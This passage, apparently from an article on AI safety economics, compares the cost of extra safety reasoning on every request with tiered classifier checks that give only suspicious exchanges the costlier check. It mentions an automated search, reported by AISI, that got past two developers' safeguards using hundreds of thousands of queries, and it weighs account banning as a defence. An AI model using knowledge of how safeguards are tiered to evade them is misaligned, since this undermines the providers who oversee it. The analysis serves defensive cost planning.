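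Both models are now old, and later safeguards have put less emphasis on longer reasoning for every request, possibly because of the cost. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, 10,000 extra reasoning tokens cost $0.40, or $40 million a day for a provider with 100 million exchanges a day. The provider's own costs are lower than its list prices, but the total would still be large. Anthropic's newer classifiers avoid such a cost by giving only suspicious exchanges the more expensive check. If the provider used the extra reasoning on only one exchange in 100, the cost would fall to $400,000 a day at list prices.

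Extra checking has not stopped every attack. The automated search that AISI reported in February 2026 got past two leading developers' safeguards, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries. A provider may therefore gain more from detecting and banning the accounts that send so many queries than from making the model think longer about each query.
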